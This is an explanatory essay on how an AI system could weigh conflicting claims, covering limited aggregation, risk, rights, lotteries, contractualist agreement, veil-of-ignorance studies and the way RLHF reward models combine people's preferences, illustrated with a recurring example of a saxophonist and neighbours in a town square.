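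Joe Horton ridicules this result by imagining that each decision requires pressing a button. Someone whose arms were too short to reach both pairs of buttons at once would have to save the limbs and then the fingers, while someone with longer arms could prevent the death and the paraplegias. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant, and that two choices count as one only if making the first restricts the second. On this view, an AI that is free to make both choices would save the limbs and fingers, even though it would reject that combination if it were offered as a single option.

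### The same decision many times

Wu gives an example in *Aggregation and Reductio* while defending limited aggregation. Suppose that saving 20 arms outweighs saving a life, and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving an arm, but saving fingers never outweighs saving a life, however many fingers are saved. An AI must make three choices on three days, each affecting different people.

| Day | What limited aggregation saves | What it gives up |
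|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows the rule, but over the three days the AI saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers when it could have saved twice as many of each.

Wu thinks a defender must decide whether the AI should consider each choice by itself or plan the whole sequence. If it considers only Monday's choice, the people in danger on Wednesday give it no reason to do anything, because nothing it does on Monday affects them. If it plans ahead, it saves two lives on Monday, even though it would have saved the arms if Monday's choice had been the only one.

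Horton objects that planning ahead makes Monday's decision depend on whether the AI will still be running on Wednesday, and that taking each day separately makes the result depend on whether the choices come one at a time or all together. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other approach, and that the problem also arises outside limited aggregation. In one example, a machine gives you $10,000 each time you turn up its electric shocks by a barely noticeable amount. Each increase seems worthwhile, but after 1,000 of them you have $10 million and are in excruciating pain, and you may well wish you had never started.

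Planning seems much better for an AI system, because a developer chooses the rule for all its decisions in advance and may know roughly how many it will make. The right rule would then depend on how widely people use the system. That isn't so strange, since a regulator can ignore the exhaust from one car and still set limits for ten million.

The square shows what can go wrong without planning. Suppose the AI receives a thousand separate requests for things such as music, late deliveries and floodlights. Each would raise one applicant's welfare by 50 and lower the welfare of each of the same thousand neighbours by 0.06. If the AI considers the requests separately, it discards the neighbours' claims every time and approves everything. If the losses simply add up, each neighbour's welfare falls from 60 to zero.

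This is a mistake even on Scanlon's view. *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (van Gils, 2019) explains that Scanlon allows adding up benefits and burdens within one person's life. Each neighbour therefore has a claim of 60 against approving all the requests, which is stronger than any applicant's claim of 50. With a cutoff of one tenth, an AI that kept a running total would start counting the neighbours' losses at the 84th request, when they reached 5.04 each. A running total doesn't help with Wu's example, because the losses there fall on different people each day.

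### Risk before and after the outcome

A one-in-a-million chance of death could be a tiny claim or a very strong one. On what philosophers call the *ex ante* view, the AI judges claims before anyone knows the outcome. If someone would lose 60 in welfare by dying, the chance lowers their expected welfare by 0.00006, a thousandth of what a neighbour loses from the music. On the *ex post* view, the AI considers what people will actually suffer. If a million people each face a separate risk of this size, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will die, and anyone who dies will lose the full 60.

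Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses repeated risks to argue against limited aggregation. Wu retells the case with a larger number, replaced here by a million. You walk down a corridor past a million buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, whose winner will die. Pressing one button seems fine, since people drive to the chemist for aspirin at some small risk to others, and the last press is no more dangerous than the first. But pressing them all cures a million headaches and certainly kills someone, which limited aggregation forbids.

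Suppose an AI runs a service that sends drivers to deliver painkillers, one delivery to each of a city's ten million residents. Each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random resident. About ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is roughly one in 22,000. On the *ex post* view, the service trades about ten lives for the relief of ten million headaches, so the AI should shut it down. On the *ex ante* view, each resident gets relief from a headache in return for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which many would accept.

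The *ex ante* view looks better here because the same people get the benefits and bear the risks. Vaccination is similar. Rethink Priorities, following the philosopher Johann Frick, explains that a vaccine can be in everyone's interest beforehand even if it is almost certain to seriously harm a few people. Such a vaccine is hard to justify on the *ex post* view, because those few will have strong complaints. That view would also rule out much ordinary driving.

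But the *ex ante* view can also favour the wrong people. In another case from Rethink Priorities, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. An AI can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping Amy prevents half a death on average, while helping the others prevents two. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy's claim probably wins on the *ex ante* view, because it is much stronger than any of the others. It is hard to see why the AI should let four times as many people die on average because the risk is spread across more people.

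In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar argues that we should take both views into account. He thinks this can explain why a life matters more than any number of headaches, why a small enough risk of death can still be worth taking to prevent many headaches, and why people may go on taking such risks even when they know some will eventually cause serious harm. This seems the most promising approach, though a designer would still need to decide how much weight to give each view.

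Better predictions make the problem worse. If the AI learns which resident a delivery will kill, that person's claim rises from 0.00006 to 60, and the AI should cancel the delivery. A developer who relied only on the *ex ante* view could keep such claims weak by not collecting the data.

### What makes a claim strong

Limited aggregation also depends on a theory of what people have at stake. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon distinguishes subjective standards, which are based only on the preferences of the people affected, from objective ones. The two can rank claims differently. A man who would go hungry to build a monument to his god prefers the monument to food, but Scanlon considers his claim to food stronger than his claim to help with the monument.

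Suppose the man's desire for food has a strength of 30 and his desire for the monument has a strength of 40. If preferences alone determine the strength of claims, an AI should help with the monument before it feeds a hungry stranger whose desire for food is 35. A hedonist would compare the man's suffering from hunger with the joy the monument would bring. The suffering is usually greater, but perhaps not for someone so devout. An objective-list theorist can put health first, though the monument would also have some weight if the list includes achievement or religious life.

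Scanlon thinks we do use objective standards, but he admits the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we might call food more urgent because we already believe people should help each other get it. A preference theorist could also accept that the monument would be best for the man and still deny that other people must help pay for it. This reply seems sensible, but it makes the strength of a claim depend on more than Voorhoeve's account allows.

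The choice of theory can also decide whether a claim counts at all. Suppose two of the saxophonist's neighbours need silence for their evening prayers, and each desires it with strength 40. On a preference theory, both claims are relevant, and together they outweigh the saxophonist's by 80 to 50. If the music would barely affect how the two feel, a hedonist AI would discard their claims, no matter how many other neighbours had similar ones.

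A cutoff also changes people's incentives to exaggerate. With a cutoff of 5, a neighbour gains nothing by claiming to lose 0.12 instead of 0.06, but a thousand neighbours who each claimed to lose 6 would easily win. An objective standard gives some protection, because it is easier to overstate a dislike of jazz than to fake a medical record.

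## Personal rights, lotteries and principles people can accept

Even if the AI discards small claims, it still has to measure how much the saxophonist values the music and how much it disturbs each neighbour. A town that distrusts those measurements could instead protect people by leaving some matters entirely to the person concerned, giving everyone with a claim a chance of winning, or having the AI follow principles that everyone affected could accept.

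### Two readers and one book

Most liberals think other people's preferences shouldn't count on some private matters, such as whether someone sleeps on their back or their side. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that even a little of this freedom can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. In his example, two people, usually called Lewd and Prude, could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would rather Prude had to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it.

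| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose an AI decides who gets the book, and gives each person the final say between reading it themselves and nobody reading it.

1. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so the AI ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
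2. Prude would rather leave it unread, so the AI ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. To be consistent, the AI must rank "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it".
4. But both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it".

Sen proved that if people can have any preferences at all, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

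An AI that adds up preferences avoids the contradiction by giving up the freedom. If a first choice scores 2, a second 1 and a last 0, "Prude reads it" gets 3, "nobody reads it" gets 2 and "Lewd reads it" gets 1. The AI therefore makes Prude read a book that Prude finds indecent, partly because Lewd likes the idea. The danger grows with the number of people. If someone prefers to sleep on their side with a strength of 20, and a million strangers each prefer with a strength of 0.00003 that this person sleep on their back, the strangers win with a total of 30. An AI told to satisfy everyone's preferences about everyone else's lives would leave nobody with a secure private life, and famous people would probably fare worst.

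Julian Blau showed in 1975 that Sen's conflict arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about each other's choices. If the AI filters out these preferences, Lewd gets the book, even though both would rather Prude had it. Sen thought that liberals might sometimes have to override a unanimous preference in this way, and that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's choices.

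Allan Gibbard instead proposed in 1974 that people could trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would get an outcome they prefer. But once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so somebody might have to check that Prude reads it. Offering the book to one person first can also remove the conflict, but the AI could then determine the result by choosing whom to ask first. If the AI asks Prude first, Prude takes the book to keep it from Lewd. If it asks Lewd first, Lewd takes the book because Prude would refuse it.

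Robert Nozick argued that rights should limit the available options before anyone ranks them, rather than be part of the ranking. That seems the best model for an AI, which would then never make Prude read the book without Prude's consent, whatever the effect on total welfare. It doesn't settle the dispute in the square, though, because the neighbours can hear the saxophone. A private sphere protects someone who practises through headphones, but to extend it to playing outdoors, the town would have to decide whether a loss of 0.06 is small enough to ignore.

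### Giving everyone a chance

When several people have claims to something only one of them can have, an AI can draw lots. John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) defends lotteries using a narrower idea of a claim than Voorhoeve's. For Broome, a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that they get it, for instance because they need or deserve it. He argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

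A kidney can't be divided, so when two patients have equal claims to one, Broome would have doctors choose between them by lottery. The loser at least gets a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which patients whose claims have strengths of 51 and 49 get chances of 51% and 49%.

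Brad Hooker objected in 2005 that a weighted lottery could give medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger instead of someone who would otherwise die. A defender of lotteries can answer that fairness is only one consideration and that preventing a death outweighs it here. This answer is sensible, but it makes lotteries useful mainly when claims are close in strength.

In the square, the AI can divide the evenings without a lottery. If it treats everyone's stake as a claim in Broome's sense, the saxophonist has a claim of 50 and the neighbours together have 60, so there is music on 50/110 of the evenings, or five in every eleven. Compared with silence, this lowers total welfare by about 4.5, assuming that gains and losses are proportional to the share of evenings with music. With a million neighbours, there would be music about one evening in 1,200. Under proportional fairness,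 the AI never ignores the saxophonist completely, but the saxophonist has little protection against a large crowd.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that the case for lotteries is stronger when many organisations use the same system. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. If four employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranked list, three-quarters of the applicants get no interviews. If the applicants' claims are about equal and each employer instead draws lots separately for the same number of interviews, only about 32% (0.75⁴) get none.

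Jain and colleagues propose giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery among those near the cutoff. In one simulation, this lowered expected utility by about 2%. When there were at least three organisations, the share of people whom every organisation rejected fell by more than 20%. They also used Swiss records from 2003 to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, so that those people could get help finding work. Of the quarter of people with the highest predictions, about 63% did stay unemployed that long. Allocating half of the places by lottery lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

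The loss is small partly because the predictions barely distinguish between people near the cutoff, which is a good reason to draw lots even if one rejects Broome's theory. But the 0.8 points measure how often help went to the long-term unemployed, and the loss in welfare could be larger if the people who lost their places needed help much more than those who gained them. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries everywhere. Defendants in a criminal trial, for example, aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals.

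The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies Broome's theory to the choice of an AI's principles, where people may have claims of different strengths and also disagree about values. Drawing lots between principles is harder to accept than drawing lots for a kidney, because many people would think the losing principle was the right one.

### Why helpfulness isn't enough

Somebody has to decide where rights and lotteries apply. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that such decisions should come from a fair process, and they describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They find human intentions and "helpful, honest and harmless" incomplete as aims. They also think the usual justification for these aims is the wrong kind, because it overlooks the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect.

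Suppose the council wants a silent square, and the AI carries out this wish perfectly while politely answering everyone's questions about the timetable. The saxophonist can still ask why the council's intention should settle the matter. Pointing out that the AI did what the council meant, or that most residents found it helpful, doesn't answer that question.

Gabriel and Keeling argue that principles from a fair process could be justified to the public, would cover more situations and could vary with the context. Under their account, even an obedient AI may be misaligned, for instance if it serves the council at the residents' expense. Gabriel and colleagues add that the principles should come from public deliberation, and mention projects that seek feedback from representative samples or from the communities a system affects most.

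People who disagree about principles may also disagree about the process, such as whether only the neighbours or the whole town should take part. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary from the philosophy research lab MINT, reports a related criticism by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov. They argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions all fail to make an AI's morally controversial outputs legitimate when people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling could reply that people often accept results they dislike if they consider the process fair, as voters do after an election.

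That reply is weaker for someone who loses every time. A fair assembly could vote against the saxophonist every year. A process may therefore need limits on what it can decide. Gabriel argued in 2022 that AI in a society's main institutions must support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst-off.

### Simulated agreements

Consulting everyone about every decision would be far too slow. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI should estimate what people would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when more is at stake. The idea comes from a theory of how humans make moral judgements, which Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024) set out in *Resource-rational contractualism*.

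In one version, the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product, the same multiplication as in Nash welfare, with having no agreement as the fallback. The AI can't usually calculate this exactly, so it chooses a method *m* that maximises

expected Nash product of the result of *m* − cost of using *m*

Following an existing rule takes little computing. Simulating a negotiation between everyone affected takes more, but is more accurate. Suppose a rule against music after ten o'clock has an expected product of 6, minus 0.1 for computing, while a simulated negotiation has an expected product of 9, minus 2 for computing. The AI should simulate the negotiation, because 7 is more than 5.9. If simulation would raise the product only to 6.5, the AI should follow the rule.

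In an example from Levine and colleagues, a town bans noise after ten, but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. An AI that knows about the agreement and understands the ban's purpose could allow the party.

They also tested four language models on 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague. Models told to follow rules did well in ordinary cases but badly when breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers, and models that first chose between the two methods came in between. But Levine and colleagues used the theory to write the "correct" answers themselves, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory but doesn't test whether the theory is right.

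A more serious problem is that bargaining favours people who can do well without a deal. Suppose two people must agree on how to share £100, and without an agreement one would get £60 and the other nothing. The Nash product is largest, at (80 − 60) × 20 = 400, when the first person gets £80 and the second gets £20. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory of human judgement fails to distinguish self-interested bargaining from justifying oneself to others, a distinction that matters most when the parties are unequal.

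In a comment published in June 2026, Iason Gabriel and Matija Franklin recommend a modified theory centred on impartial deliberation. They would use it both to find principles for AI and to guide an AI's moral reasoning efficiently. This would help with unequal power, since impartial people wouldn't give someone more just for having a better alternative. Both also worked on the 2025 proposal, so their comment is more a development of the idea than an independent assessment.

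### Choosing behind a veil

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to make people impartial by having them choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average. In the square, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people would have an expected welfare of 59.96 with silence and 59.95 with music. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore pick silence, while Rawls's would pick music, giving up 0.01 of expected welfare to avoid any chance of ending up at 20.

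In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus, some in much denser fields than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the dense fields. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

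| Study | People analysed | How it differed | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Participants read about the harvest | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 776 | The same, with more people | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 707 | Participants played a live game | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew that the other members were bots | 4.5 times higher |
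| 5 | 196 | The principles had no descriptions, only charts and the labels "A" and "B" | No clear effect |

Just under 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, according to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023). In the second study, 66% of people who had made this choice behind the veil and benefited from it chose the same again after learning that they would now do better under the other principle. Among people who had known their field from the start, 30% did.

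Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains these choices better than fear of risk does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify choices they made for other reasons. It is also odd that the veil made people more likely to help bots, which presumably have no interest in trees. The fifth study suggests the effect may depend on wording, since "most disadvantaged" could prompt people to think about fairness.

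The second and third studies were preregistered and replicated the basic result in larger samples, though the effect was much smaller than in the first. All five studies came from the same team and country. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports that the researchers wanted to see whether the results would hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI.

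Not all related experiments find that people favour the worst-off. In work that Norman Frohlich and colleagues published from 1987 onwards, people often preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total, an option the harvest game didn't include. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance led people to favour the greater good. Even the harvest researchers say in the magazine Nautilus that such experiments can't replace democratic ways of choosing principles for AI.

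### Whether agreement protects unusual tastes

Everyone in the harvest game wanted the same thing, so we can't tell from it whether people behind a veil would protect someone who wants something strange. Simulated agreements may protect such a person badly. Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI could save effort by using "reasonable priors", or typical values, for details it doesn't know about the people affected. An AI might then assume that playing in the square would raise the saxophonist's welfare by 5, as it might for an average resident, when the true figure is 50. Under the Nash rule, with a fallback of 0 for everyone, that mistake would mean 224 neighbours are enough to stop the music instead of 1,253.

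The noise-ban example works because everyone consents to the party. If silence is the fallback in the square, every neighbour loses from the music, and any one of them can refuse it. The saxophonist can't compensate them, because that would take 60 and playing is worth only 50. If the saxophonist starts with a right to play, each neighbour could give up 0.055 in exchange for silence. The square would be silent either way, but the saxophonist's welfare would be 20 without the right and 75 with it. Bargaining therefore protects people with unusual tastes only if they start with some right to indulge them.

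Scanlon's version of contractualism doesn't give neighbours this kind of veto, because each neighbour's objection is weaker than the saxophonist's. But Scanlon bases objections on "generic reasons", the reasons people in a given situation would generally have. Most people can see why someone would want to play music or earn a living, but a person whose greatest joy is reciting train timetables in the square would find it harder to show that their objection to a ban is as strong as it feels.

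People may be more willing to protect unusual pleasures if they choose general principles instead of voting on particular activities. Someone behind the veil has only one chance in 1,001 of being the saxophonist, but a much better chance of enjoying something that the neighbours find odd. They would therefore have a reason to let every resident apply for evenings in the square, for any activity within a noise limit, and to draw lots when too many apply. With twenty applicants, each would get about 18 evenings a year. The AI wouldn't need to know how much anyone likes the saxophone or train timetables, but the saxophonist would gain only about 2.5 of the original 50.

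## How training on human feedback combines preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chat models, pools the choices of people who disagree. It therefore applies a rule for combining their preferences, even though developers rarely choose that rule deliberately.

### From comparisons to a trained AI

RLHF has three steps:

1. People read a prompt and two answers, and choose the answer they prefer.
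2. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers, to predict these choices.
3. Developers train the AI to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons:

chance that someone prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

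If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 5, the chance is 99.3%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula suits a single person who sometimes chooses carelessly. If 60 people out of 100 prefer A, it treats A as slightly better and the other 40 choices as noise, though those 40 people may want something else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people really disagree, fitting one set of scores determines whose preferences win as well as estimating them.

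### Why broadly acceptable answers win

In an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival. Halpern and colleagues prove this by showing that the best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward score always means a higher predicted win rate, so both scores rank the answers in the same order.

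Suppose residents compare three chatbot answers about how often the town should allow music in the square. Sixty per cent rank "every evening" first, "alternate evenings" second and "never" last. The other 40% rank "alternate evenings" first, "never" second and "every evening" last.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evening | 60% and 60% | 60% | 0 |
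| Alternate evenings | 40% and 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Never | 40% and 0% | 20% | −1.24 |

"Alternate evenings" gets the highest score, although most people would rather have music every evening. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer alternate evenings to every evening, when only 40% actually do. The third step of training then magnifies the lead. At a fairly strong setting, a lead of 0.31 makes "alternate evenings" about 20 times more likely, relative to "every evening", than it was before.

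This rule favours answers that few people strongly object to, which seems reasonable for a public timetable. Critics say that it rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate loses to one that everyone finds tolerable.

The result can also depend on how many near-duplicate answers the chatbot produces, which has nothing to do with what people want. If it produces three paraphrases of "alternate evenings" that people like just as much, each version's Borda score falls to 58%, because each is now also compared with equally liked versions. "Every evening" still has 60% and wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates.

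Developers also often replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, a method called the Copeland rule. This step may look like data cleaning, but it reverses the decision here because "Every evening" beats both other answers.

### What comparisons conceal

Noisy choices carry some information about how much people care, because someone who barely cares will choose almost at random. But the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A person who prefers A by 5 units chooses it 99.3% of the time, so doubling the strength of that preference raises the rate by less than one percentage point.

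Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit of welfare and 30% prefer B by 5. The share of comparisons that A wins is

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% ≈ 51.4%

so the reward model scores A higher. But average welfare is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 higher with B.

No analysis of the same data could fix this. If everyone instead preferred A by 0.055, A would also win 51.4% of comparisons, but in that case A would be the better answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer isn't a linear function of how much better it is. Two populations can then produce identical comparison data but differ in which answer has the higher average welfare.

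The saxophonist does badly under this method. Suppose one unit of welfare counts as one unit in the formula, and developers ask everyone in the square equally often. The saxophonist has 50 at stake and almost always chooses music. A neighbour with 0.06 at stake chooses silence 51.5% of the time. With at least 34 neighbours, silence wins most comparisons, whereas it would need 834 to win under the plain sum. If the neighbours always chose silence, two would be enough.

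However, Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average welfare. Their proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features, that everyone cares equally strongly overall, and that developers can ask about every possible trade-off between features. The equal-strength assumption excludes cases where a few people have far more at stake than the rest.

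### When everyone agrees and training gets it wrong

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text rather than storing one for each answer, because it must also score answers that nobody has compared. As a result, even an answer that everyone prefers can score lower than its rival. Luise Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features.

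*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one person. In the numerical version below, that person cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The person prefers A to C, and C to B. If the total size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because A differs from the other two answers mainly in detail. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the model wrongly ranks B above C. With several people, disagreement limits the weights even if nobody imposes a limit, because large weights make the model's predictions confidently wrong for whoever disagrees.

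Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of limited size. They also show that unanimity holds for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

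Developers can also change how they fit the scores. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, penalise scores that contradict unanimous or majority preferences. On real data from a study of deliberation, this produced 16% fewer such contradictions than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting.

These proofs show that unanimity can fail but not how often, and large groups are seldom unanimous anyway. Developers also usually adjust the features during training instead of holding them fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failure matters more when developers train an AI on a few written principles and treat each principle as a voter. An answer could then score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

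### How much welfare a method can lose

Comparisons can't always identify the best answer, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare a method might lose. Distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 3 could leave people with a third of the average welfare they might have had. The paper puts each person's welfare from an answer between 0 and 1. It multiplies differences in welfare by a number β before using the Bradley–Terry formula, so a higher β means more consistent choices.

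Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost evenly, so the data don't show which answer is special. That answer has an average welfare of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a method that effectively picks at random among many answers will probably miss it.

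Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024. In Nash learning, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, rather than to score each answer. The model's predictions decide the winner of a game in which two AIs answer the same prompt. Training aims for an AI that no rival would beat more than half the time. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, that AI gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other, the AI always gives that answer.

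| Method | Distortion if the AI can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near its earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β and at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

The figures are for large β. Nash learning does well because even the AI with the highest average welfare can't beat it. An AI with vastly higher average welfare would win most comparisons, so there is a limit to how far Nash learning's welfare can fall short of the best.

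RLHF's worst cases arise when developers compare answers that the AI would seldom give. Suppose β is 10. Three people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If developers almost always compare A and B with C, A wins 0.027% of its comparisons and B wins 0.035%, so B gets the higher score. This does no harm if the AI can learn to answer C. But if the penalty for changing its behaviour prevents it from learning to answer C, training pushes it towards B, although A gives people more than 300 times as much welfare on average.

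Developers often collect comparisons of answers that their own AI produced, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers match the AI's own exactly. The title of a later paper by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which Halpern and colleagues cite, suggests that theorists still disagree about how much these worst cases matter.

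Nash learning also doesn't especially protect minorities. In the example of the three timetables, "every evening" beats each of the other two, so Nash learning selects it even though it is the last choice of 40% of the residents. When the only options are music and silence, Nash learning gives the neighbours the outcome they prefer whenever RLHF does.

### Asking for more and training more than one model

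One remedy is to collect slightly more information from each person. Suppose half the people like jazz by 5 units, half dislike it by 5, and each person compares a jazz playlist with something else twice. Each person's two choices will match 98.7% of the time. If nobody cares about jazz, they will match half the time. People choose jazz 50% of the time overall in both cases, so developers can tell the cases apart only if they keep track of which choices came from the same person.

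Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person can reveal the full range of preferences in a population. A single comparison can do the same if people also say whether they *strongly* prefer an answer. Developers could then use Nash welfare or another rule that accounts for inequality. But Ge and colleagues still assume that everyone cares equally strongly overall, so they assume an answer to the problem of interpersonal comparison.

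Other methods change how developers use the data. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which fits reward models to different groups and trains the AI for whichever group it serves worst. If answer A scores 9 with one group and 2 with another, and answer B scores 4 and 3, the method chooses B. As usual with maximin, the weakness is that the first group loses 5 points so that the second can gain 1.

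Developers can also keep several reward models without favouring the worst-served group. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to choose and weight a small set so that if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the models that score A higher have 60% of the weight. The AI could then show several answers, look for a statement that most people accept, or pick one of the reward models at random each time.

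Personalisation estimates a reward function for each user. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers usually describe each user as a mixture of a few common preference patterns. Personalisation works well for someone who wants short answers or jazz recommendations, though it may also reinforce people's existing views. It can't settle a dispute about the square, because the saxophonist and the neighbours have to share one timetable.

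### Setting a limit on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method for such shared decisions. They first use each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome. They then summarise all the AI's decisions in an "impact vector", which records how much more of each feature those decisions produce than coin tosses would.

Suppose an AI allocates kidneys, and on average its choices produce 0.3 more units of "years of life gained" than coin tosses would, but 0.1 fewer units of "years spent waiting". Nadia gives these features weights of 2 and 1, so her welfare is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Omar gives them weights of 0.5 and 3, so his welfare is 0.5 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.15, which means that by his own weights he would be better off if the AI tossed coins.

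Everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of the same few numbers, so finding the AI with the highest total welfare is a standard optimisation problem. Designers can also set a minimum welfare for each person, or a minimum average for a group. For example, suppose the AI in the square makes two kinds of decision.

| | Effect on Nadia | Effect on Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Nadia on music | +5 | −3 | +2 |
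| Favour Nadia on lighting | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Favour her on both | +6.5 | −4 | +2.5 |
| Favour her on music and Omar on lighting | +3.5 | −2 | +1.5 |

Without a floor, the AI favours Nadia on both. If nobody may fall below −2, it gives Omar his way on lighting, which protects him with the smallest loss in total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always has the same effect as giving extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor could be zero, so that nobody does worse than with coin tosses, or it could let each person lose up to 5% of their maximum possible gain. Designers could also let people lose more when the public gains more.

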